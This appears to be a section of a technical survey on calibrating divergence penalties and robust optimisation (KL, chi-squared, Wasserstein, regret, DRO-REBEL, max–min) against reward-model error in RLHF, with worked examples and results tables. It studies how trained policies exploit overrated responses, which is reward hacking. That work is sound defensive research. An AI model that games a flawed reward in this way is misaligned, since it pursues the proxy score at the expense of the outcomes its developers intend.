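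The best alternative policy always gives a single response, i. Its lead over the trained policy in proxy reward is r̂ᵢ − E_π[r̂]. By adding δ to response i's reward, the adversary raises the alternative's reward by δ but the trained policy's by only δ · πᵢ. The worst-case regret is therefore

δ + max(r̂ᵢ − δ · πᵢ) − E_π[r̂]

where the maximum is over all responses. To lower it, the policy should give more probability to high-scoring responses that it currently gives too rarely. The best policy follows a "water-filling" rule. Set a level t so that the amounts by which proxy rewards exceed t add up to δ. Every response above t except the best one gets probability (r̂ᵢ − t)/δ, and the best one gets the rest. If the responses above t fall short of the best score by more than δ in total, the rule raises t until they don't.

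For example, if three responses have proxy rewards 2, 1.5 and 0, and δ = 1, the level is 1.25, because 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The table compares the resulting policy with plain DRO and with maximising the proxy.

| Method | Probabilities | Average proxy reward | Worst-case reward | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximise the proxy | 1, 0, 0 | 2.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Plain DRO | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 1.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
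| Minimise regret | 0.75, 0.25, 0 | 1.88 | 1.13 | 0.38 |

With δ = 6, plain DRO gives all three responses equally often. The regret policy gives them 47%, 39% and 14% of the time, so it still follows the proxy's ranking. It approaches the uniform policy only gradually as δ grows.

Wang and colleagues prove that the regret policy earns at least as much true reward as plain DRO if the proxy ranks the responses correctly. But in that case maximising the proxy does at least as well as either method, so neither is needed. When the ranking is wrong, plain DRO can do better. If the true reward for the first response in the example is only 1 point, plain DRO earns 1.25 and the regret policy earns 1.13.

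The regret policy is especially weak against an isolated, severely overrated response. Suppose a prompt has a million possible responses, and the reward model gives one of them 20 points and the rest zero. Plain DRO always gives the high-scoring response until δ exceeds 20, then switches to the uniform policy. The regret policy always gives the high-scoring response until δ exceeds about 20 million. To hedge against one of the other responses deserving more, it would have to spread probability over all of them and give up too much proxy reward. Unlike KL and chi-squared penalties, neither method accounts for how rare the response was under the reference policy.

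### Testing regret on a language model

A language model has too many possible responses to list, so the practical method works with a sample. It draws 16 responses to each prompt and adds a bonus to their proxy rewards, weighted towards responses with high scores and low probabilities within the sample. In effect, the method hedges among responses that the current policy already gives, which avoids the problem of gibberish.

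The method also replaces the maximum in the regret formula with a smooth approximation, which shares the bonus among several responses. In theory, this changes the objective by at most τ · log n, where τ is a smoothing temperature and n is the number of possible responses. With τ = 2 and responses of up to 128 tokens, as in the experiment, that limit is thousands of points. This is too loose to help much in judging the approximation, so the evidence for the method is mainly experimental.

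Wang and colleagues trained a 0.5-billion-parameter policy on prompts from a public dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness. The baselines included PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and GRPO, which scores each response relative to others for the same prompt. None of the methods had a KL penalty in its objective. A separate reward model was the judge. The table gives the highest average improvement in the judge's score during training, over five random seeds, and the KL divergence at that point.

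| Method | Peak improvement | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.20 | 27.2 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 38.8 |
| Ensemble mean | 0.94 | 33.3 |
| Ensemble, variance-penalised | 1.00 | 36.2 |
| Plain DRO | 0.79 | 33.3 |
| Regret, bonus to one response | 1.17 | 29.1 |
| Regret, shared bonus and growing budget | 1.43 | 32.5 |

The full regret method did best, and plain DRO did worse than no protection. But the simpler regret method, which gives the whole bonus to one response, did worse than GRPO. Its lead over plain DRO, 1.17 to 0.79, is probably a better measure of the benefit of regret than the full method's lead, 1.43 to 0.79. The full method also used a budget δ that grew as the policy moved away from its starting point, whereas plain DRO's budget was fixed.

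The ensembles' low scores are weak evidence against using ensembles, because their five members started from different and mostly smaller models than the proxy used with GRPO. But the variance-penalised ensemble does illustrate why β and γ need not match. It subtracted the full variance, which corresponds to γ = 0.5, while the policy's KL coefficient, β, was zero. Setting γ to zero as well would have meant using the ensemble's minimum.

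The judge is a reward model, so the experiment measures agreement with that model, not with people. It also labelled the 20,000 comparisons used to fine-tune the proxy, and it guided the choice of settings for the regret method, including a search over 20 combinations for the full version. After fine-tuning, the proxy agreed with the judge on 85.7% of held-out pairs. The methods' results were much closer together with a larger proxy that agreed on 95.2%, and differed more with a raw proxy that agreed on 73.6%. One would expect this if hedging matters mainly when the proxy is often wrong.

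### Uncertain prompts and preferences

The third approach allows for changes in the data distribution. Robust versions of DPO, the method that fits a policy directly to comparisons, minimise the worst average loss over all distributions near the one in the training set. *TPO* (Jian and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three ways in which this distribution can shift. The mix of user groups may change, the prompts within a group may change, or people may give different preferences for the same pair of responses. Some earlier methods limit only the overall shift, and others cover only changes in groups or only changes in preferences. *TPO* sets a separate limit for each kind of shift.

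Their treatment of labels has a simple consequence for the policy. Let M be β times the difference between the log density ratios of the preferred and rejected responses. The DPO loss is log(1 + exp(−M)), which keeps falling as M grows. If an adversary can flip the label with probability ε, the worst-case loss rises by ε · M whenever M is positive. The robust loss for a single comparison is therefore lowest at a finite value,

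M = log((1 − ε)/ε)

With ε = 0.1, this is 2.2. The preferred response's density ratio should then be 9 times the rejected response's if β is 1, and about 3.5 billion times if β is 0.1. Allowing for wrong labels therefore limits how far the policy moves, as a divergence penalty does, but the limit can be very loose.

Researchers disagree about which part of the data to protect. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) treats prompts and responses as reliable and guards only against errors in the preferences, on the grounds that more data is unlikely to settle what people really prefer. *Distributionally Robust Token Optimization in RLHF* (2026) focuses more on new prompts after deployment, and uses KL and chi-squared sets over spans of tokens. A policy penalty typically averages over the training prompts, so it doesn't account for a different mix of prompts after deployment.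 If a kind of prompt makes up 1% of training and 20% of actual use, its errors count 20 times as heavily in use as in training.

### DRO-REBEL

The most detailed comparison of uncertainty sets around preference data comes from Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*. They start from REBEL, which takes two responses to a prompt and trains the policy to minimise the squared mismatch between the change in their relative log-probabilities and the difference in their proxy rewards. Their robust version, DRO-REBEL, minimises the worst average loss over a KL, chi-squared or Wasserstein set of distributions around the data.

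The same duality applies, but it now reweights training examples instead of responses. The KL set weights each example by an exponential of its loss. The chi-squared set ignores examples with losses below a threshold and weights the others in proportion to how far their losses exceed it. The Wasserstein set penalizes how quickly the loss changes when an example changes slightly. A mislabelled example can have a very large loss, so the KL version may concentrate on the worst mistakes in the data.

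DRO-REBEL treats the reward model as fixed. The KL and chi-squared sets only reweight examples, so an overrated response stays overrated. The Wasserstein set can also change the reward differences slightly, because its measure of distance includes them. Distribution shift is a different problem from overoptimisation, though Sahu and Wells describe it as "also known as *overoptimization*". A policy can overoptimise a faulty reward model even if its users and their prompts never change.

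The theory assumes that rewards are linear in known features, that the policy has a similarly simple form, and that the data vary enough in every direction. With n examples, the error in the policy's parameters then shrinks at least as fast as n^(−1/4) for all three sets, so halving the bound takes 16 times as much data. Sahu and Wells also prove a faster rate of n^(−1/2), at which halving the bound takes four times as much data, but this rate requires the sets to shrink so quickly that they may no longer contain the true distribution. For KL and chi-squared, the limit on the divergence must fall like 1/n² to achieve the faster rate, but it can fall no faster than about 1/n if the sets are to contain the true distribution.

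A simulation with 15 user groups and a chi-squared set showed this trade-off. When the limit fell like 1/n, the set contained the observed mix of groups about as often as intended, but the error shrank at roughly the slower rate. The error shrank faster when the limit fell like 1/n², but the set soon excluded the observed mix most of the time. It therefore seems hard to get both fast learning and protection against a real shift.

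Sahu and Wells also tested the methods on language models. In one test, they trained GPT-2 on preferences that gave 10% weight to anger and 90% to fear, then changed those two weights. The chi-squared version had the most stable reward across the changes. In another, they trained a one-billion-parameter model on pairs of objectives such as honesty and verbosity. The robust versions did better than ordinary DPO and REBEL on three objectives that weren't used in training.

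The third test trained models on one dataset and measured them on another. A "win" meant that training had raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

| Method | Wins, 1 billion parameters | Wins, 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 72.1% | 72.9% |
| Wasserstein DPO | 73.5% | 74.2% |
| KL DPO | 74.1% | 75.4% |
| REBEL | 73.8% | 75.0% |
| Wasserstein REBEL | 76.1% | 76.9% |
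| KL REBEL | 76.4% | 77.3% |
| Chi-squared REBEL | 77.3% | 78.0% |

The margins of error are between 1.1 and 1.7 points, so the results favour the robust versions of REBEL over the ordinary one but don't clearly separate the three sets. The 2025 version of the paper also gives the chi-squared method's worst-case loss a factor of √(2ρ), where ρ is the limit on the divergence, but the correct factor is √(1 + ρ). For ρ below a half, the printed formula has no minimum, so it is unclear which objective the chi-squared runs used. The win rate compares probabilities on existing pairs of responses, so a policy could improve on this measure and still write worse responses of its own, which is where overoptimisation would appear.

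## How strong should the penalty be for a given reward error?

The bounds for KL, chi-squared and Wasserstein penalties each give a best strength if developers know the size of the reward error and how far training will move the policy. Both are hard to know in advance, because the distance depends on the strength chosen and a sample of the reference policy's responses can miss the most damaging errors.

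### The tightest bound for each penalty

Let s be the standard deviation of the reward error under the reference policy or, for a KL penalty, its sub-Gaussian parameter, which is at least as large. The earlier bounds on a policy's average error add the penalty to a term that shrinks as β grows, s²/(2β) for KL and s²/(4β) for chi-squared. Each bound is tightest when its two terms are equal, which happens at

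KL: β = s/√(2 · KL)

chi-squared: β = s/(2√χ²)

For a Wasserstein penalty, the best λ is the error's steepest slope, or Lipschitz constant. A higher λ discourages useful changes without adding protection.

For all three divergences, the best penalty strength λ is the rate at which the worst-case reward error rises with a small increase in divergence. Under KL and chi-squared, that error grows like the square root of the divergence, so the best λ falls as the divergence grows. Under Wasserstein, the error grows linearly, so the same λ is best at every distance.

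In the earlier example, a change raises the probability of the good half of the responses from 0.5 to 0.9. If the reward model overrates the good half by 0.5 points and underrates the rest by 0.5, and the two halves are a distance of 1 apart, then s is 0.5 and the Lipschitz constant is 1.

| Penalty | Divergence or distance | Best strength | Limit on the rise in average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | 0.368 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
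| Chi-squared | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| Wasserstein | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The average error actually rises by 0.40, so the chi-squared and Wasserstein limits are exact here.

### The distance depends on the strength

The KL and chi-squared formulas are circular, because developers need the divergence to set β, but β determines the divergence. In the example, if the proxy scores the good half 2 points above the rest, the best KL policy at β = 0.58 gives good responses 97% of the time, not 90%. Recalculating with the larger divergence gives a β of 0.47, which moves the policy even farther. Repeating the calculation settles at a β of about 0.44, where the policy gives good responses 98.9% of the time.

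That resting point maximizes proxy reward minus s · √(2 · KL), so it gives the best guaranteed improvement for an error of this size. The guarantee is 0.42 points, and the true reward rises by 0.49.

The calculation settled only because the KL divergence between two halves can't exceed log 2. Suppose instead that proxy scores under the reference policy follow a Gaussian distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and that s is still 0.5. The best policy then has a KL divergence of 1/(2β²). Developers who expect a divergence of 2 would set β to 0.25, but the policy would reach a divergence of 8. Correcting for that gives a β of 0.125 and a divergence of 32, then 0.0625 and 128, and so on without end. The proxy gain and the worst-case error both grow in proportion to √(2 · KL), so moving farther from the reference policy always improves the bound when s is below the proxy's standard deviation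 and always worsens it when s is above.

One solution, used by Huang and colleagues, is to calculate β from the KL divergence of a chosen comparator policy instead of the trained policy's. If the comparator's divergence is 2, β stays at 0.25 wherever the trained policy ends up. If the error is sub-Gaussian in both directions, the trained policy loses at most 2s · √(2 · KL), or 2 points, relative to that comparator. The square-root penalty described earlier also removes the distance from the formula, but the policy still faces an abrupt choice between staying and moving far away.

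Checking a finished policy involves no circularity, because developers can measure its divergence and then use the β that gives the tightest bound, even if they trained with a different β.

### The worst true reward with a given correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, by Zixuan Liu, Xiaolin Sun and Zizhan Zheng, also uses a square root, but describes the error by a correlation instead of a standard deviation. The policy maximises its worst-case average true reward over all reward functions that have correlation ρ with the proxy under the reference policy.

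Scale the proxy ẑ and the true reward z to have mean 0 and variance 1 under the reference policy. Any true reward in the set has the form

z = ρ · ẑ + √(1 − ρ²) · v

where v has mean 0 and variance 1 and is uncorrelated with ẑ. The correlation fixes the proxy part, and the adversary chooses v. Its average under the new policy is E_π₀[(L − 1) · v]. Some of L − 1 may be proportional to ẑ, and v can't exploit that portion because it is uncorrelated with ẑ. The mean square of the remainder is χ² − E_π[ẑ]², so the lowest possible average true reward is

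ρ · E_π[ẑ] − √(1 − ρ²) · √(χ² − E_π[ẑ]²)

The adversary reaches this value by setting v to a negative multiple of the remainder. For policies that act over many steps, the averages and the divergence use occupancy measures.

Dividing this by ρ gives the proxy reward minus a penalty of strength √(1 − ρ²)/ρ. In the same units, Laidlaw and colleagues use a strength of √(1 − ρ²). The table compares the two strengths and gives the improvement each method guarantees for a policy with an average scaled proxy reward of 1 and a chi-squared divergence of 1.56.

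| | ρ = 0.9 | ρ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength, Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.44 | 0.92 |
| Strength, worst case over v | 0.48 | 2.29 |
| Guaranteed improvement, Laidlaw and colleagues | 0.51 | −0.36 |
| Guaranteed improvement, worst case over v | 0.57 | −0.29 |

The penalty with the better guarantee has the larger strength because that strength multiplies a smaller quantity. Laidlaw and colleagues penalize all movement away from the reference. Liu and colleagues penalize only movement that the proxy doesn't account for, so a policy whose density ratio rises linearly with proxy reward incurs no penalty.

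This comes from splitting the proxy differently. Laidlaw and colleagues write the proxy as a multiple of the true reward plus a remainder, then assume that the remainder's average under the policy is as high as its variance allows. A remainder that met this assumption would usually be correlated with the true reward, but the split makes the two uncorrelated, so their bound is too pessimistic. The two guarantees are still above zero for exactly the same policies, those for which E_π[ẑ] exceeds √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The same policies are therefore certain to improve on the reference under either guarantee, but the policy with the highest guarantee can differ.

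As the correlation ρ rises from 0.1 to 0.9, Laidlaw and colleagues' penalty strength falls by a factor of 2.3, while the worst-case method's falls by a factor of about 20. A mistaken ρ therefore matters much more for the worst-case method.

### Results in five tasks

Liu and colleagues tested the method, which they call max–min, on the five tasks that Laidlaw and colleagues had used for their occupancy penalty, ORPO. In the table, higher is better and glucose rewards are in thousands. The worst-case columns use the scaled reward, under which the reference policy scores zero, and leave out states and actions that the reference policy never visits.

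| Task | ρ | True reward, reference | True reward, ORPO | True reward, max–min | Worst case, ORPO | Worst case, max–min |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | 0.3 | −1,004 | −666 | −750 | −19,600 | −268 |
| Pandemic | 0.7 | −12.0 | −12.8 | −11.0 | −5,310,000 | −63 |
| Glucose | 0.9 | −79.7 | −49.7 | −48.2 | −27.5 | −1.7 |
| Gridworld | 0.4 | 5.96 | 9.10 | 8.24 | −1.51 | −1.37 |
| Chatbot | 0.4 | 15.97 | 16.51 | 16.32 | −1.84 | −0.10 |

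Max–min had better worst-case performance than ORPO in every task, as expected, since it trains for the worst case. ORPO had higher true reward in three tasks and max–min in two.

Every worst-case figure is negative. The reference policy would score zero and is among the candidates, so the best possible worst case can't be below zero. Either training failed to find the optimum or the divergence estimates were badly off. None of these policies was guaranteed to improve on the reference.

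Part of the difference between the methods comes from how well they estimate the density ratio. ORPO's second network received few updates per round, and in the traffic task its policy spent about 0.04% of its time in states and actions that the reference never visited. Training that network longer halved this share and improved ORPO's worst case in the four multi-step tasks. The longer training also raised ORPO's true reward in the pandemic and glucose tasks but lowered it in the other two.

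A variant of the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, such as speed, acceleration and the gap between cars. This excludes the strangest rewards, so the worst case for the same max–min policy in the traffic task improves from −268 to −0.06. A policy trained on the smaller set has a worst case of 0.20 in traffic and 0.65 in the pandemic task, and these values are guarantees if the features are right. But the pandemic proxy leaves out political cost, and when the worst case could include the true reward's features, the values fell to −0.12 in traffic and −0.17 in the pandemic task.

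### Choosing the correlation

Liu and colleagues chose the values of ρ in the table by training policies at values from 0.1 to 0.9 and keeping the one with the best worst case. They didn't measure ρ, and they say there is "currently no principled method for selecting its optimal value". Their procedure doesn't need the true reward, unlike the usual tuning of ORPO. But it scores each policy by its worst case at the ρ used to train it, so different policies are scored under different assumptions. For any fixed policy with a positive proxy gain, assuming a higher correlation makes the worst case look better.

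The choice of ρ had large effects. In the glucose task, setting ρ to 0.8 would have given a true reward of −33.3 thousand instead of −48.2 thousand. In the full results for four tasks, max–min beat the reference policy in only 13 of 36 combinations of task and ρ. In the traffic task, it did so only at ρ = 0.3 and 0.4.

At ρ = 0.1 and 0.2, the traffic, pandemic and glucose policies all earned much less true reward than the reference. Excessive caution can't explain this, because a low ρ should make a policy cautious by keeping it near the reference. The cause was probably the optimisation itself, perhaps noise in the estimated density ratios.

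When nothing is known about ρ, the paper suggests starting with a moderate value, based on results at 0.3 and 0.4 in the traffic task and the gridworld. That advice would have failed in the pandemic and glucose tasks, where policies trained at 0.4 did far worse than the reference.

A more direct approach is to obtain the true reward for some of the reference policy's actions and calculate the correlation. The standard Fisher z-transformation then gives a confidence interval. With 100 labelled actions and a sample correlation of 0.4, the 95% interval runs from 0.22 to 0.55, which corresponds to penalty strengths from 4.4 down to 1.5. With 1,000 actions and the same sample correlation, the strengths run from 2.7 down to 2.0. Cautious developers would use the lower end of the interval for ρ. Liu and colleagues also propose minimising the largest regret over all plausible correlations, but they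 haven't tested either idea.

### A pilot sample and a growing budget

For a language model, a stronger reward model can stand in for the true reward. Wang and colleagues' regret method needs a budget for the total reward error, and they suggest using a pilot study to set a starting value. Developers generate responses from the initial policy, score them with both the proxy and the stronger model, and base the budget on the absolute differences. The two models' scores need to be on a common scale first, because otherwise a difference in units would count as error.

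The budget then grows as the policy moves. The reason is the earlier bound for a KL penalty, applied to the size of the error:

E_π[|e|] ≤ β · KL(π, π₀) + β · log E_π₀[exp(|e|/β)]

Wang and colleagues treat the last term as a constant and use

budget = base + α · KL(π, π₀)

where α takes the place of β. A KL penalty tolerates errors whose worst case grows in the same way with distance, so choosing α is much the same problem as choosing β.

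The pilot gives the mean absolute error, but the constant in the bound is an exponential moment, which can be far larger. If one response in 100 is wrong by 10 points and the rest are right, the mean absolute error is 0.1, while the last term at β = 1 is 5.4. In that case, a base set from the pilot is much too small for the bound to hold.

The experiments don't settle how well the pilot works, because the runs with a growing budget used α times a smoothed KL estimate and no base. The team set α to 10, the largest of the five values it tried.

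### Ensembles and confidence sets

An ensemble of reward models can be used to estimate reward error without a judge, but disagreement between the models doesn't reveal errors they share. Suppose five reward models share an error with standard deviation 0.8, and each also has an independent error with standard deviation 0.6. If developers average the five scores, the error of the average has a standard deviation of 0.84, but an estimate based on the models' disagreement would be only 0.27. A β based on that estimate would be about a third as large as it should be.

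In the chatbot task, Liu and colleagues tried an ensemble of five models that differed only in their random seeds, so they were likely to share errors. Averaging their scores raised true reward from 15.97 to 16.12, a smaller gain than from either max–min or ORPO. Wang and colleagues standardised each model's scores before combining them because the models in their ensemble used different scales, so disagreement between the models no longer measures error in the original reward points.

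Preference data can also limit the error directly. Ahmed, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning*, treat the responses to a prompt as points in a network, with a link between any two that raters have compared. If the links connect all the responses, then with probability at least 1 − ε,

Σ N_ij · (e_i − e_j)² ≤ (C/γ²) · (A + log(1/ε))

where N_ij is the number of comparisons between responses i and j, A is the number of responses and C is a constant. The number γ is the smallest slope of the Bradley–Terry curve over the possible reward differences. Dividing the left-hand side by the number of comparisons gives the mean squared error in reward differences. When both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, this is about 2s², so the result limits the quantity that a chi-squared penalty needs.

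Ahmed and colleagues calculate an error radius for each response, subtract it from the proxy reward, and optimise the result with an ordinary KL penalty. Suppose that raters compare A with B 99 times and B with C once. Up to a common factor, the radii are 0.34 for A and B and 0.67 for C, so the subtraction lowers C by 0.33 relative to A. But the uncertainty in the difference between B and C is 1.0, three times as much. This gap arises because the radii measure error relative to the average of all three responses, whereas the choice between responses depends on the differences between their rewards.

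The set can be very large, since 1/γ² is about 160,000 if rewards lie between −3 and 3. Most of a language model's possible responses also never appear in a comparison, so the links don't connect them and the theorem doesn't apply. In a small grid world, the method earned 0.609, compared with 0.570 for ordinary DPO. The language-model test replaced the radii with an ambiguity score based on the probabilities of the preferred and rejected responses, and accuracy stayed at 58%. If that score is the same for every response to a prompt, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one.

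The table matches each kind of evidence with the penalties that can use it.

| Evidence | What it measures | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reference responses scored by a judge | Mean, variance, mean absolute error, correlation with the true reward | Chi-squared; cap on the density ratio |
| Disagreement in an ensemble | The variance that the models don't share | Chi-squared |
| Preference comparisons | Mean squared error in reward differences | Chi-squared |
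| Search for small edits that change the error | A lower limit on the steepest slope | Wasserstein |
| Known limits on the error | Range, and hence a sub-Gaussian s of half the range | KL; total variation |

Sampled data is least helpful for setting β when the penalty is KL, the most common choice. A known range for the errors does give a valid β, but often a very conservative one. If errors always lie between −5 and 5 and have a standard deviation of 0.5, the range gives s = 5, which makes β ten times as large as it would be for Gaussian errors with the same standard deviation.

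### Why pairwise accuracy is not enough

Developers usually evaluate a reward model by pairwise accuracy, the share of held-out comparisons in which it prefers the right response. Pairwise accuracy counts mistakes but doesn't measure their size. Wang and colleagues note that a proxy can agree with their judge even if its scores are on a different scale.

If the proxy and true rewards are jointly Gaussian, accuracy determines their correlation ρ, because accuracy equals 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π. Wang and colleagues' three proxies, with accuracies of 73.6%, 85.7% and 95.2%, would then have correlations of 0.68, 0.90 and 0.99, and the max–min strengths would be 1.09, 0.48 and 0.15.

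When errors are rare but large, high pairwise accuracy no longer implies high correlation with the true rewards. Suppose that true rewards have a standard deviation of 1, and that a reward model is perfect except that it overrates one response in 1,000, at random, by 100 points. Its pairwise accuracy is 99.9%, but its error has a standard deviation of 3.2, so its correlation with the true rewards is only 0.30, much lower than that of the model with 73.6% accuracy.

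Accuracy and correlation don't detect errors of scale. A proxy that triples every true reward scores perfectly on both, but the tripling has the same effect as dividing β by three.

### Calibration in statistics and economics

In most uses of DRO, the uncertainty comes from a limited sample, so the size of the set can be chosen statistically. Suppose 1,000 observations fall into 10 categories. The number of observations times the chi-squared divergence between the observed and true frequencies approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom. The 95% quantile of that distribution is 16.9, so a set with radius 16.9/1,000, or about 0.017, contains the true frequencies about 95% of the time. Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues brought this method into robust optimisation in 2013.

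If the planner cares only about the average of one loss, a smaller radius of 3.84/1,000 is enough. The Cauchy–Schwarz bound then puts the worst-case average 1.96 · s/√1,000 above the sample average, at the upper end of the usual confidence interval.

These radii can't replace the distance in the formulas for β. They describe how far an estimate may be from the truth, and they shrink as data accumulate. Training moves a policy away from the reference, and more data about the reference don't reduce that distance. Best-of-n sampling with n = 1,000 has a chi-squared divergence of about 499, over 100,000 times the radius of 0.004.

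The method helps with estimating s. If a pilot of 1,000 responses finds Gaussian errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, the upper confidence limit on the standard deviation is about 1.04. So ordinary sampling noise hardly changes β when errors are light-tailed.

Wasserstein profile inference, from Jose Blanchet, Yang Kang and Karthyek Murthy, requires only that the set contain some distribution that makes the true parameters optimal. It finds the smallest Wasserstein distance from the data to such a distribution and sets the radius at a high quantile of that distance. Because the set need not contain the true distribution, its radius can shrink much faster as data accumulate, especially when each observation has many dimensions. An equivalent rule for reward models would include just enough reward functions to make the truly best policy optimal for one of them. That would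 avoid guarding against harmless errors, but the statistical theory covers only sampling noise, not the errors of a reward model that extrapolates badly to responses outside its data.

The economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent faced a problem similar to choosing β. In their models, a decision-maker distrusts a forecasting model and prepares for a worse one, with a penalty on the KL divergence between the two. They set the penalty strength by asking how easily a statistician could tell the models apart. The detection-error probability is the average chance of picking the wrong model from the available data. At 50%, the data are useless for distinguishing the models. If the probability is near zero, a statistician could already tell from the data whether the worse model was true. Common choices are 10% or 20%.

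When the evidence from N observations is roughly Gaussian, this probability is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −√(N · KL/2), where KL is the divergence per observation. The probability is 10% when N · KL is about 3.3.

Developers can apply the test to the reward by asking which other reward functions would fit the raters' choices about as well as the proxy does. Applying it to the policy makes no sense, because they know the policy differs from the reference and want it to. When most comparisons are close and the errors are small and widely spread, each comparison contributes a KL divergence of about s²/4, so the 10% rule gives s ≈ 3.6/√N for N comparisons. With 10,000 comparisons, s is about 0.036, which developers could use in the chi-squared formula.

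Concentrated errors are harder to detect. Suppose the reward model overrates a one-in-a-million response by 20 points, when it is really no better than the others. A set of 100,000 comparisons has only an 18% chance of including that response at all, and the detection-error probability is about 45%. This is true even though s is 0.02, above the 0.011 at which the rule implies that this many comparisons should expose the error. Data of this kind therefore can't rule out the errors that a KL penalty handles worst.

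### Errors that a sample misses

A judge who scores responses directly faces the same limit. A sample of 10,000 reference responses has about a 1% chance of containing a given one-in-a-million response. If the judge finds no severe errors in the sample, the 95% upper confidence bound on their total probability is about 3 in 10,000.

The effect of that uncertainty depends on the penalty. If the missed errors could be as large as 20 points and β is 1, they could lower the guaranteed true reward by up to 11.9 points under KL, but only 0.036 points under chi-squared. Lowering the limit on how often they occur to one in a million would take about three million scored responses, and the possible loss under KL would still be 6.2 points. A limit on the size of the errors would reduce the possible loss more. If no response can be overrated by more than 5 points, the original 10,000 responses are enough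 to keep the possible loss under KL to about 0.04 points.

Scores for the trained policy's own responses are far more informative about an exploit that training has already found. The KL policy that exploits the 20-point error most fully gives the overrated response 99.8% of the time, so the first sample would almost certainly contain it. Even an exploit that appears in 1% of responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 300. Developers who score such samples during training can raise β or return to an earlier version of the policy when the judge's scores start to fall. The samples also give them a direct estimate of the policy's average error, as accurate as the judge, so they no longer depend on a worst-case bound.

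## When does a well-chosen penalty still fail?

Each penalty's guarantees depend on assumptions about the reward error, the training algorithm and the reference policy, and these assumptions often don't hold in real training.

### Small average errors

A reward model can have a small average error on its training data and still produce a policy with large regret. Tang and colleagues apply the Cauchy–Schwarz bound to prompts as well as responses. The average error in use is at most the root mean square error on the training data times √(1 + χ²), where χ² compares the prompts and responses in use with those in the training data. The factor √(1 + χ²) is at most the product of one factor for the prompts and one for the responses.

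Suppose that on one training prompt in 1,000, the reward model swaps the scores of two equally common responses, giving 1 point to a worthless response and 0 to one that deserves 1. It scores everything else correctly, so its root mean square error is only 0.032. With β = 0.1, the best policy under either KL or chi-squared gives the worthless response practically every time on those prompts. If such prompts make up 10% of actual use, the average error is 0.1. The bound is 0.147, provided the policy moves no further on other prompts. It is the root mean square error multiplied by 3.29 for the change in prompts and 1.41 for the change in responses.

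Under KL, rare responses make the problem much worse. If proxy scores lie between 0 and 1, the best KL policy can make a response up to exp(1/β) times as common as before. With β = 0.04, that is 72 billion times, compared with 13.5 times under chi-squared. The average error can't exceed this factor times the mean absolute error on reference responses, so a low enough training error guarantees a small loss. To guarantee a loss below 0.1 from this bound, the mean absolute error would have to be under 0.007 for chi-squared but about one in a trillion for KL.

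For example, suppose every response to a prompt has a true reward of 0.5, except for one with a true reward of 0 and a reference probability of one in 100,000. The proxy reward is correct for every response except that one, which it scores as 1. The root mean square error is only 0.003, yet with β = 0.04 the KL policy gives the bad response 73% of the time, and the average true reward falls from 0.5 to 0.14.

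### Penalties in training code

Nobody can compute the KL divergence between two language models exactly, so training code estimates it from sampled tokens. Let ℓ be the logarithm of the ratio of a token's probability under the trained policy to its probability under the reference. The simplest estimate is ℓ, and a popular alternative is ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1. Both are correct on average, but the second is never negative and usually varies less.

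Developers can subtract the estimate from the reward, which Lambert describes as standard in RLHF, or add it to the training loss and differentiate it, as GRPO does. In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, Tang and Munos (2025) show that differentiating a correct estimate usually gives the wrong gradient, because it ignores how the policy affects which tokens are sampled. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) used each combination to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, on mathematics. The third column of the table gives the penalty that the average update follows when the policy makes a single choice.

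| Estimate | Where it goes | Effective penalty | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ | Reward | KL | Stable |
| ℓ | Loss | None, only added noise | Often unstable |
| ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1 | Reward | KL minus forward KL | Partial or complete collapse |
| ℓ + exp(−ℓ) − 1 | Loss | Forward KL | Stable |

The third row follows from a short calculation. It may help explain the collapse, because subtracting forward KL (KL with the two policies swapped) rewards the policy for dropping responses that the reference would give.

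The last row, forward KL, is GRPO's usual choice, and it changes which reward errors are tolerated. It has f(L) = −log L, so it penalises a policy for making ordinary responses rarer but hardly at all for making a rare one common. For a very rare response overrated by E points, Φ(e) is about E − β − β · log(E/β) once E exceeds β. With β = 1, this gives 6.7 at E = 10 and 16.0 at E = 20, compared with 0.022 and 6.19 under reverse KL for a one-in-a-million response. Forward KL therefore needs a limit on the largest overrating, much as total variation does.

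The difference matters most when a response is rare because of a single token. Raising the probability of a one-in-a-million token to 0.9 gives a forward KL of 2.3 and a KL of 12.1. If the response is rare because it needs six tokens with a probability of 0.1 each, raising each probability to 0.9 gives about 10.5 for both.

For the 7-billion-parameter model at β = 0.05, subtracting ℓ from the reward gave average relative gains over GRPO's choice of 6% on familiar tasks and 19% on unfamiliar ones. For the other model, the gains were 16% and 4%. The reward came from checking answers, so these results measure how well training worked, not how well the penalty protected against reward errors.

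Even with the right estimate, code that treats each token's penalty separately computes only part of the gradient. An early token can lead into text where the two policies differ greatly, but Tang and Munos point out that a token-level loss doesn't count those later penalties against the early token.

Many implementations also clip ℓ to reduce noise. Clipping the log ratio of a whole response at 5 would cut the penalty for always giving a one-in-a-million response from 13.8β to 5β. Tang and colleagues derive a threshold that balances sampling noise against this distortion. With 1,000 prompts, eight responses to each and 95% confidence, their rule clips the most extreme 12.7% of log ratios. This may suit a developer who wants a stable estimate of the objective, but an exploit that makes up 5% of responses could fall entirely within that 12.7%.

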